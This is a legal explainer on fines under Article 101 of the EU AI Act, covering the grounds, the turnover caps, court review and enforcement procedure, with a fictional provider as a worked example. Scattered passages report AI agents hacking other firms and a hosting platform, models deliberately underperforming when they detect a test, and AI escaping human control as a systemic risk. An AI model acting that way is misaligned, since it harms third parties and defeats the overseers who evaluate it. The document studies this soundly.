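# Article 101 of the EU AI Act: Commission fines on providers of general-purpose AI models

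## What Article 101 punishes, whom it covers and since when

Article 101 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. A fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission may impose one only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. By 6 December 2026 it had fined nobody under Article 101 and had announced no formal proceedings. However, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that cases against both companies could open that month or in January.

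Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as a hybrid in which national authorities police most systems, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that break those rules.

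### Models, providers and the AI Office

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different applications. This definition appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

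The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers are already contesting the Act's scope in the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked other firms.

A provider is a company, public authority or individual that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A company based in California is covered if it places its model on the EU market. A firm that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model ordinarily provides a system rather than a model, so Article 101 does not apply to it.

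Providers of models that pose a systemic risk have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk.

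The AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, which is why Article 101 refers to "the Commission" throughout. It is also small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

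### The duties behind the fines

*Article 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and their hardware against intrusion.

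These duties are broad, and a code of practice sets them out in more detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. By September 2026 the code had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed.

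A provider that signs the code can still be fined if its conduct falls short of the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But according to the preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Meta does not infringe the Act by staying out of the code, and departing from the code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The code can still affect the amount of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made under the code into account.

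### The four grounds

The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, lists four kinds of conduct. The examples below are invented.

| Ground | Conduct | Article breached | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Infringing the "relevant provisions" of the Act | Chiefly Articles 53 and 55 | A company launches a model in the EU and never publishes a summary of its training content. |
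| (b) | Failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Article 91 | The Commission asks for all safety tests of a model. The provider sends nine reports and leaves out the two that went badly. |
| (c) | Failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested | Article 93 | The Commission asks a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. The provider goes on selling it. |
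| (d) | Failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation | Article 92 | Evaluators need access through the provider's programming interface by 1 March. The provider lets the date pass. |

Ground (a) is the least specific, because Article 101 does not list the "relevant provisions". According to the Act's preamble (Mishcon's *Recital 169*), the fines exist to make "the obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models" enforceable. This suggests that the relevant provisions are those in the Act's chapter on these models. They include Articles 53 and 55, the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the Union, and the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

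The other three grounds protect the Commission's ability to investigate and to act. The Commission does not have to prove a breach under (a) before it fines a provider under (b), (c) or (d). The provider that left out two test reports has given an incomplete answer even if its documentation is perfect and its model safe. Requiring proof of a breach first would be circular, because the Commission asks for information to find out whether the provider complies. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider may let its lawyers answer but remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The same reasoning applies to evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model for compliance where the information it has gathered is insufficient, so a provider that refuses access withholds evidence that the documents did not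 supply.

Ground (c) goes furthest. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request mitigation measures where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, even if it has not found that the provider broke a rule. A company could meet every duty in the Act and still risk a fine because it disagreed with the Commission about how dangerous its model is and acted on its own view. Its protection is that the courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act.

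### Intention and negligence

All four grounds require that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". The Act does not define these words, and no court has yet applied them to Article 101. But the Commission's power to fine cartels has long depended on the same phrase, and the Court of Justice interprets it in a way that makes it hard for companies to argue that they acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

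In *Schenker* (2013), a case about price agreements among Austrian freight forwarders, the Court held that a company meets the condition when it cannot be unaware that its conduct restricts competition, whether or not it knows that it is breaking the law. The forwarders had relied on a lawyer's advice that their arrangement was legal, but the Court ruled that such mistaken advice does not save a company from a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court applied the same test to data protection, after a Berlin regulator had fined a property company over its storage of tenants' data. It held that a fine requires intention or negligence, but that the regulator need not show that the company's management acted or even knew.

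The Court will probably treat Article 101 the same way, since the wording is identical. It would then not help a provider to argue that it misread the Act or that an engineer withheld the test reports without telling the board. For grounds (b) to (d), the condition should rarely be hard to meet, because a company that has received a written request with a deadline can hardly be unaware of the request.

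Ground (a) is more open to dispute, especially for systemic risk. Whether a company has assessed a risk well enough is a matter of degree, and Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, points out that officials have little prior experience or scientific consensus to draw on about how to prevent harm at scale. A provider could fairly argue that it could not have known its precautions were too weak. The code of practice weakens that defence somewhat, because it describes concrete practices that the Commission has accepted as adequate. If an AI agent does something nobody ordered, its unpredictability does not excuse a provider that neglected to test for such behaviour or to contain it, because the fault at issue is the provider's own.

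### How the article came about, and the year without fines

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only applications, so it had no duties or fines for model providers. Bertuzzi writes that the public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 led policymakers to include the underlying models. According to europeansources.info, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after the launch. Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. The compromise text put the new fines in Article 72a, after the proposal's two articles on penalties. This article was later renumbered as Article 101.

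The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date. Point (b) brings forward the chapters on general-purpose AI models and penalties to 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101". Providers therefore had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from August 2026. (The copy of Article 101 on artificialintelligenceact.eu carries the date 2 August 2025, which does not account for the exception.) The 2026 amending law postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the date for Article 101.

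The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the one-year interval but does not give the legislators' reason for it. The Act's structure suggests one. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and request measures are in Articles 91 to 93, which belong to Chapter IX. Point (b) does not bring that chapter forward, so these powers also began on 2 August 2026. Three of the four grounds for fines punish failure to comply when the Commission uses these powers, so they could not have applied before then. If fines had started earlier, the Commission could have imposed them under ground (a) but would have had no formal means of gathering evidence.

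The year also gave providers time to put the code of practice into effect, as it had appeared barely three weeks before the duties began. The AI Office used the year to build up its enforcement staff and structures and to hold what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It still regards these dialogues as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases they do not resolve.

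Article 101 does not settle whether the Commission may fine a breach that began and ended in the year before its power to fine took effect. This matters because OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks before the power took effect.

Under Article 111(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period applies to each model separately, so a provider that released one model in June 2025 and another in June 2026 has extra time only for the first. The text postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without saying which, so a provider might argue that it need not yet answer an information request about an old model. The Commission would presumably reply that the grace period is for getting documents and safeguards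 in order, and that answering a request needs no such preparation.

### The division of work with Article 99

Article 99 is the Act's general penalty clause, and news reports often confuse it with Article 101 because both include a figure of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Under the amended text, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state sets its own penalty rules within common limits, and its authorities or courts impose the fines. These fines apply mainly to companies that make, import, distribute or use AI systems, and to the bodies that certify those systems. The limit is €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices such as manipulative systems, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for false information. Under Article 99, whether a breach was intentional or negligent is one of ten factors in deciding on a fine, whereas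 Article 101 allows a fine only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

Supervision is no longer split cleanly between national authorities for AI systems and the Commission for models. Since the 2026 amending law, Article 75(1) makes the AI Office exclusively competent for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both, as with ChatGPT and OpenAI's models. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company develops both the system and the model, such as those in products under EU safety legislation and those used in the administration of justice.

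The new Article 75c(4) lets the AI Office impose the penalties of Article 99(3) to (7), rather than fines under Article 101, for the systems it supervises. The same regulator can therefore fine one company under two sets of rules. If OpenAI failed to document a model, the Commission would fine it under Article 101. If ChatGPT failed to tell users that they were talking to a machine, the AI Office would fine OpenAI under Article 75c, within the limits of Article 99.

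The maximum fine can depend on whether the case concerns a model or a system. A provider that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover in a model case, but only up to 1% in a system case. For a prohibited practice, the AI Office can impose a fine of up to 7% in a system case, more than twice the 3% limit that Article 101 sets for any model.

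## How large a fine can be and how the Court can change it

The ceiling on a fine under Article 101 is the larger of two amounts:

**maximum fine = max(€15 million, 3% × T)**

T is the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million. The fixed amount is the limit below that turnover, and the percentage is the limit above it.

For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the limit is €15 million, or 15% of its annual sales. A provider with a turnover of €500 million also faces a limit of €15 million, but that is only 3% of its sales, and the limit stays at 3% for any larger provider. The limit is therefore highest, relative to sales, for the smallest providers. A start-up with sales of €10 million could in principle be fined one and a half times its annual sales.

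Article 99(6) protects small and medium-sized companies from this result by limiting their fines to the lower of the two amounts, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A new Article 99(6a) does the same for somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps), except where they engage in prohibited practices. The start-up with €10 million in sales therefore risks at most €300,000 for most breaches of the rules on AI systems, but up to €15 million for a breach of the rules on models. The legislators did not add a similar paragraph to Article 101 when they amended the Act in 2026, so a small model provider has to rely on the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

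### Which year counts

Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding" financial year is the one before the infringement, the opening of proceedings or the decision to impose the fine. The choice hardly matters for a company with steady sales, but it can change the maximum fine tenfold for a fast-growing AI laboratory.

Anthropic is a good example. Sacra, an investment research site that draws on the company's stock market filing, gives its revenue as $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. News reports agree with Sacra's quarterly figures. Fortune (2026) reported $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported $17 billion for the third. Three percent of revenue is about $138 million for 2025 and $997 million for the first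 nine months of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue only equals the third quarter's, revenue for the year will be about $50.2 billion and the ceiling about $1.5 billion, about eleven times the figure for 2025.

Suppose a company with these revenues broke the rules in July 2026, and the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027 and imposed a fine in 2028. The preceding financial year would be 2025 if counted from the infringement, 2026 if counted from the opening of proceedings and 2027 if counted from the decision. If the opening date determined the year, the Commission could raise the ceiling elevenfold by waiting from December 2026 to January 2027 to open proceedings. Faisal names those same two months as possible dates for opening the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

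Judging by the case law, the relevant year is probably the one before the Commission's decision. EU competition law limits fines to 10% of turnover "in the preceding business year", which the EU courts normally take to mean the last full year before the decision. In *Britannia Alloys* (2007), a member of a zinc phosphate cartel had sold its business and had no turnover in that year. The Court of Justice allowed the Commission to use the company's last full year of normal activity instead, because the ceiling must reflect a company's real economic position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also counts back from the fining decision in its guidelines on fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

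The Court will probably read the near-identical words of Article 101 in the same way. If so, a growing provider's maximum fine would rise during the investigation, giving the provider a reason to settle early. A provider whose revenue collapses would benefit from delay, although *Britannia Alloys* suggests that it could not escape a fine by selling its business first.

### Whose turnover counts

A developer with a turnover of €200 million might belong to a technology group with a turnover of €300 billion. If the limit is based on the developer's own turnover, 3% is €6 million, so the €15 million limit applies. If it is based on the group's turnover, the limit is €9 billion.

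In competition law, the group's turnover would count. The courts apply fines to an "undertaking", an economic unit that can consist of several legally separate companies. Under *Akzo Nobel* (2009), they presume that a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary exercises decisive influence over it, unless the parent proves otherwise. The Court of Justice applied the concept of an undertaking to data protection in *ILVA* (2025), a case about a Danish furniture chain that had kept former customers' data. Prosecutors had sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner, taking the parent group's turnover into account, but the trial court considered only the chain and imposed 100,000. The Court of Justice held that the maximum fine under the GDPR depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

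But Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover. The GDPR's provision on fines uses the word "undertaking", and its preamble refers to competition law for the meaning. Article 99 of the AI Act also limits fines by the turnover of the "undertaking". The 2026 amendments sharpen the contrast, because the new Article 75(1), reproduced by EUR-Lex, distinguishes "the same provider" from "providers forming part of the same undertaking". On that wording, a provider is one member of an undertaking, and a group can contain several providers.

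Article 101 is more naturally read as referring to the provider's own turnover, because courts are reluctant to enlarge a penalty beyond its wording and the legislators used a broader word in Article 99. To count the whole group's turnover, the Commission would have to argue from the purpose of the fines, and it would have serious arguments. Article 101(3) requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a limit of €15 million would not dissuade a group that earns that much in half an hour. Groups would also have a reason to place their models in subsidiaries with little revenue.

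The dispute will not arise for every group. If the parent places the model on the market under its own name, the parent is the provider and its turnover counts on either reading. An investor with a large minority stake but no control would not normally form one undertaking with the laboratory. If a group buys a laboratory after an infringement, the competition case *YKK* (2014) suggests that the laboratory's own turnover limits the fine for the period before the purchase.

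### From the ceiling to an actual amount

When setting a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take "due account" of proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider commitments the provider made under a code of practice or under Article 93(3), which allows the Commission to make commitments to reduce a systemic risk binding.

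Given the nature and gravity of each breach, a late training summary should draw a smaller fine than a failure to secure a dangerous model. Duration matters because many of the duties are continuous. A provider that never publishes the summary, for example, infringes the Act every day the model is on the market. Article 101 does not specify whether commitments, such as those in the code of practice, lower a fine or raise it. A provider that signed the code and largely followed it can expect some leniency. If a provider signed the code but ignored it, the Commission could treat the breach as more serious because the provider knew what was expected.

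Article 101 lists fewer factors than the ten in Article 99(7), and does not mention the company's size and market share, the money it gained from the breach, its cooperation or whether it reported the breach itself. The Commission can still consider these under proportionality, and would be wise to, since a company that reports its own failures would otherwise have no assurance that this counts in its favour. The preamble to the 2026 law also calls on authorities to take account of other fines for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate. That passage concerns AI systems in very large platforms and search engines, but the principle applies generally.

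The Commission appears to have published no method for turning these factors into an amount. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the procedure, contains no formula for the fine and no definition of turnover. In competition cases, however, the Commission has followed public guidelines since 2006. It takes up to 30% of the company's sales of the products concerned, multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted, often adds an entry charge, and then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.

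That formula would be hard to apply under the AI Act. If a laboratory sells only its model and earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, a fine of 10% of its EU sales for each of two years would equal 5% of its worldwide turnover, which is above the 3% ceiling. Most fines on such companies would then be capped at 3% and would not reflect differences in gravity. The Commission will need either much lower percentages or a looser assessment of each case.

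### How Article 101 compares with other EU laws

The ceiling in Article 101 is low by the standards of EU digital law. Where the table gives both a percentage and a fixed amount, the higher one applies (Article 99 treats smaller companies differently, as described above). Daily penalties are percentages of average daily turnover or income.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for misleading information | Daily penalty |
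|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (models) | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million | None |
| AI Act, Article 99 (systems) | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | 1% or €7.5 million | Up to 5%, for systems under the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act (online platforms) | 6% | 1% | Up to 5% |
| Digital Markets Act (dominant "gatekeeper" platforms) | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches | 1% | Up to 5% |
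| GDPR (personal data) | 4% or €20 million | No separate limit | None |

Under Article 101, a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as a breach of the safety duties, which makes the article stricter on such answers than Article 99, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The GDPR also allows its highest fine when a company denies a regulator access to information.

Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million (about $1 billion) on Google under the Digital Markets Act, as Soares reports. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had turnover of just over $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was about 0.25% of that, or one fortieth of the Digital Markets Act's maximum.

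The Commission's fine on the social network X under the Digital Services Act was smaller but may have been much closer to the limit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. X does not publish accounts, but the press estimates its annual revenue at roughly €2 billion to €3 billion, which would put the 6% limit between €120 million and €180 million. The limit would be higher if the turnover of X's parent group counted. The Commission said it based the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringements, the same three factors as in Article 101, but gave no formula.

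### Whether 3% is enough to deter

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. On that view, a maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover looks weak. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in a quarter of its revenue. Delaying the model for further safety tests then costs it about 2% of annual turnover in lost sales each month. If the company thinks there is an even chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is 1.5% of turnover, so skipping the tests is profitable even before counting customers who would have gone to a competitor. If the company is growing and a fine comes quickly, the fine is even smaller relative to current revenue. For example, 3% of Anthropic's 2025 turnover equals about 18 hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

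But the Commission has a stronger sanction than the fine. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and losing the EU market would cost most large providers far more than 3% of turnover. A provider that refuses commits a further infringement, and in competition law the ceiling applies to each infringement separately. If the Court takes the same view of Article 101, fines for several breaches could together exceed 3%. The comparison with lost sales also overstates the gain, because making sales costs money, while a company owes a fine whether or not it makes a profit. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter despite record revenue.

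This reply is convincing only if providers believe that the Commission will use its powers. Withdrawing a popular model would anger its users in Europe, and fining American companies strains relations with the United States. After the Google decision, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Google fine also suggests that a higher ceiling would not by itself lead to higher fines. For the largest companies, how likely the Commission is to act probably matters more than whether the limit is 3% or 6%.

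### The daily penalty that Article 101 does not create

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 tells the Commission what to consider in "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", but no part of the article allows the Commission to impose such a payment, sets a rate for it or names the conduct that would trigger it. The paragraph on judicial review refers only to fines. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft or from another law. (The drafting is careless elsewhere too: in the European Commission's consolidated text, the sentence on commitments reads "shall also into account", without its verb.)

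The procedural regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on limitation periods, but the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a penalty that the Act does not contain. In 2026 the legislators added daily penalties for AI systems but not for models. The new Article 75c(5) lets the AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income on companies whose AI systems it supervises, in seven listed situations.

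The lack of daily penalties matters most when a provider refuses to give evaluators access to a model. A daily penalty of 5% of average daily turnover would exceed a single fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and keep growing. Under Article 101, the provider knows in advance the most it can be fined for that refusal, unless the Commission starts a new case over a new request.

### Review by the EU courts

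A provider can challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg. The provider has two months from the day the Commission notifies it of the decision, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance. If it misses the deadline, the fine becomes final.

Challenging a fine in court does not suspend the duty to pay. The EU's financial rules let a company either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, usually from a bank, until the case ends. The company can ask the President of the General Court to suspend payment without a guarantee, but it must show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. A large company will rarely show such harm, because money can normally repair a financial loss. A start-up facing a fine larger than its annual sales might succeed if no bank would guarantee the sum and payment would bankrupt it.

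The General Court then has two tasks, the first of which is to review whether the decision is lawful. It can annul all or part of the decision if the Commission lacked the power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. In this review, it cannot replace the decision with its own, and it tends to leave the Commission some room for judgement on complex technical questions.

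The Court's second task concerns only the amount of the fine. Article 261 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows EU regulations to give the Court unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, and Article 101(5) does so. The preamble, reproduced by Mishcon, refers to Article 261. The Court can therefore cancel, reduce or increase the fine even if the Commission's calculation contains no legal error. However, the provider normally has to raise the arguments itself.

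The difference matters when the Commission has asked a provider to withdraw a model and then fined it for refusing. The Court can review only the legality of the request, but it can set the fine at whatever level it considers right. A provider could therefore fail to show that the request was unlawful and still pay a much smaller fine, for example because scientists could honestly disagree about the danger.

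In *Google Android* (2022), the General Court upheld most of the Commission's finding that Google had abused its dominance through its contracts with phone makers, but annulled one part of it. The Court then made its own assessment of the fine and cut it from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. The judgment came four years after the Commission's decision.

The Court can also raise a fine. In *BASF and UCB* (2007), two chemical companies challenged their fines for a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, held that the Commission had wrongly combined a worldwide cartel, for which it was too late to impose fines, with a later European one. It cut UCB's fine from €10.38 million to €1.87 million. But it also recalculated BASF's fine, including the discount for cooperation, and raised it by €54,000. Such increases are rare,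 and this one was small, but a provider that challenges its fine risks having it raised.

Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months, on points of law only. The Court intervenes if the General Court made a legal error or the fine is so excessive that it is disproportionate, but it does not reconsider what amount would be fair.

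## How a proceeding runs, from opening to decision

The only procedural step that Article 101 itself prescribes is that the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before fining it. The other procedural rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 after a committee of member states gave a favourable opinion. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the Commission was drawing on precedents. The Digital Services Act is an obvious precedent, and several of the rules below match those in that Act.

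According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to fine began to apply. The gap hardly matters, because no case could have gone from opening to fine in that time.

Suppose a fictional company, Norvik, releases a model in the EU in October 2026. The model is large enough for the law to presume that it poses a systemic risk. A software firm that builds on the model complains to the AI Office that the model gives usable instructions for breaking into hospital networks.

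### Before a case opens

The Commission can use all its investigative powers before it opens a proceeding. The AI Office would probably start with a structured dialogue, in which Norvik would explain its tests and safeguards. The Act allows but does not require such a dialogue before an information request, an evaluation or a measure.

In January 2027 the Commission sends Norvik a request for information. Article 91, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can choose a simple request, where it can fine a company only for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or a formal decision, where it can also fine a company for not replying. The AI Act has only one kind of request, and Norvik risks a fine whether it gives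 such an answer or doesn't reply. In February Norvik sends nine test reports and leaves out the two with bad results.

If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model after consulting the AI Board. A warning from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the Office, can prompt such an investigation. The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies how Norvik must give access and by when. It can also set minimum connection speeds so that Norvik cannot provide access that is too slow to be useful.

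The access can go far beyond the programming interface (API) that customers use. The European Commission's list in the implementing regulation includes source code, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state, and every level of access Norvik's own employees have. It also includes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

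The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Evaluators might need only the API to check whether the model refuses to help hackers, but they need more access than that to find out whether it hides abilities when it detects a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites the example of OpenAI's o3 model. When the independent evaluator METR tested o3 in 2025, it warned that its set-up could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance by the model.

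The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel or under the EU's procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Norvik can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

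Under Article 93, the Commission can then request measures, including withdrawing the model. If Norvik offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, for example by blocking certain cyber capabilities, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission must normally hear Norvik before requesting a measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act extends to model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 18, in the version on EUR-Lex (2024), gives a company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible after the decision and promptly review that decision.

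The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens a proceeding, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The order can keep the model off the market. If the missing reports leaked and described a successful attack on a hospital, the Commission could try to block Norvik's model within days.

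### Opening, preliminary findings and reply

In January 2028 the Commission opens a proceeding against Norvik. The implementing regulation sets no minimum level of evidence for opening a proceeding and no deadline for finishing one. It also does not require the Commission to announce the opening.

The Commission next sends its preliminary findings, for example that Norvik negligently gave an incomplete answer and failed to assess a systemic risk. Norvik has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The minimum reply period is 14 days under the Digital Services Act and four weeks in competition cases.

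The reply may have at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. That allows roughly 35,000 words or more, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence, so Norvik should have room to make its case. The three-week deadline is a tighter limit if Norvik has to commission new tests to answer the findings.

### What Norvik can see of the Commission's file

Norvik can ask for access to the file once it has received the preliminary findings. What it learns depends on who does the reading.

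| Who reads | What they normally see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik itself | All documents that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out | Norvik may use them only for this case and related proceedings under the Act |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | All accessible documents on the file, without redactions | They accept terms of disclosure and may not pass the contents to Norvik |
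| Nobody on Norvik's side | Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel, the Act's advisory forum and public authorities | The Commission may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement |

Suppose the findings rely on a report from a rival laboratory that tested Norvik's model. Norvik's engineers receive the report without the rival's secret test method. Norvik's outside expert reads the full report and can tell the Commission that the method is flawed, but cannot explain the flaw to the engineers.

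Within a week of getting access, the outside advisers can ask the Commission to give Norvik a version without the secrets, or to let more outside advisers read the document. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, where the request is essential to the defence. If the rival refuses, the Commission decides. An adviser who joins Norvik or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

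The Commission can limit even the advisers' access. In exceptional circumstances, it may withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the party that supplied it outweighs the document's importance for the defence. It may also provide redacted documents instead of full access to avoid "a disproportionate delay or administrative burden".

The same rules protect Norvik's own secrets when the Commission wants to show them to someone else. The Commission can require Norvik to mark each secret, justify the claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted version. If Norvik does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, Norvik has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

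### Decision, closure and reopening

After the reply, the Commission can fine Norvik. The Digital Services Act expressly limits such a decision to objections the company has been able to comment on. The AI Act has no such provision, but the right to be heard should impose the same limit. If the Commission found a new breach in Norvik's reply, it would have to send further findings before fining Norvik for it.

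The Commission closes the case by decision if it sees no grounds for a fine. When a complaint started the case, as here, the Commission must first let the complainant comment.

The Commission can reopen a closed case against Norvik if Norvik breaks a binding commitment, if measures prove ineffective, if the closure rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The word "including" before this list suggests that other reasons could suffice. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows only three reasons for reopening a case that ended with commitments.

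### How long the Commission has

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, starts a new five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, apart from any time during which a Commission decision is before the EU courts. For Norvik's incomplete answer, the periods run as follows:

| Date | Event | The Commission can fine until |
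|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Norvik leaves out two reports | February 2032 |
| June 2027 | The Commission requests access to the model | June 2032 |
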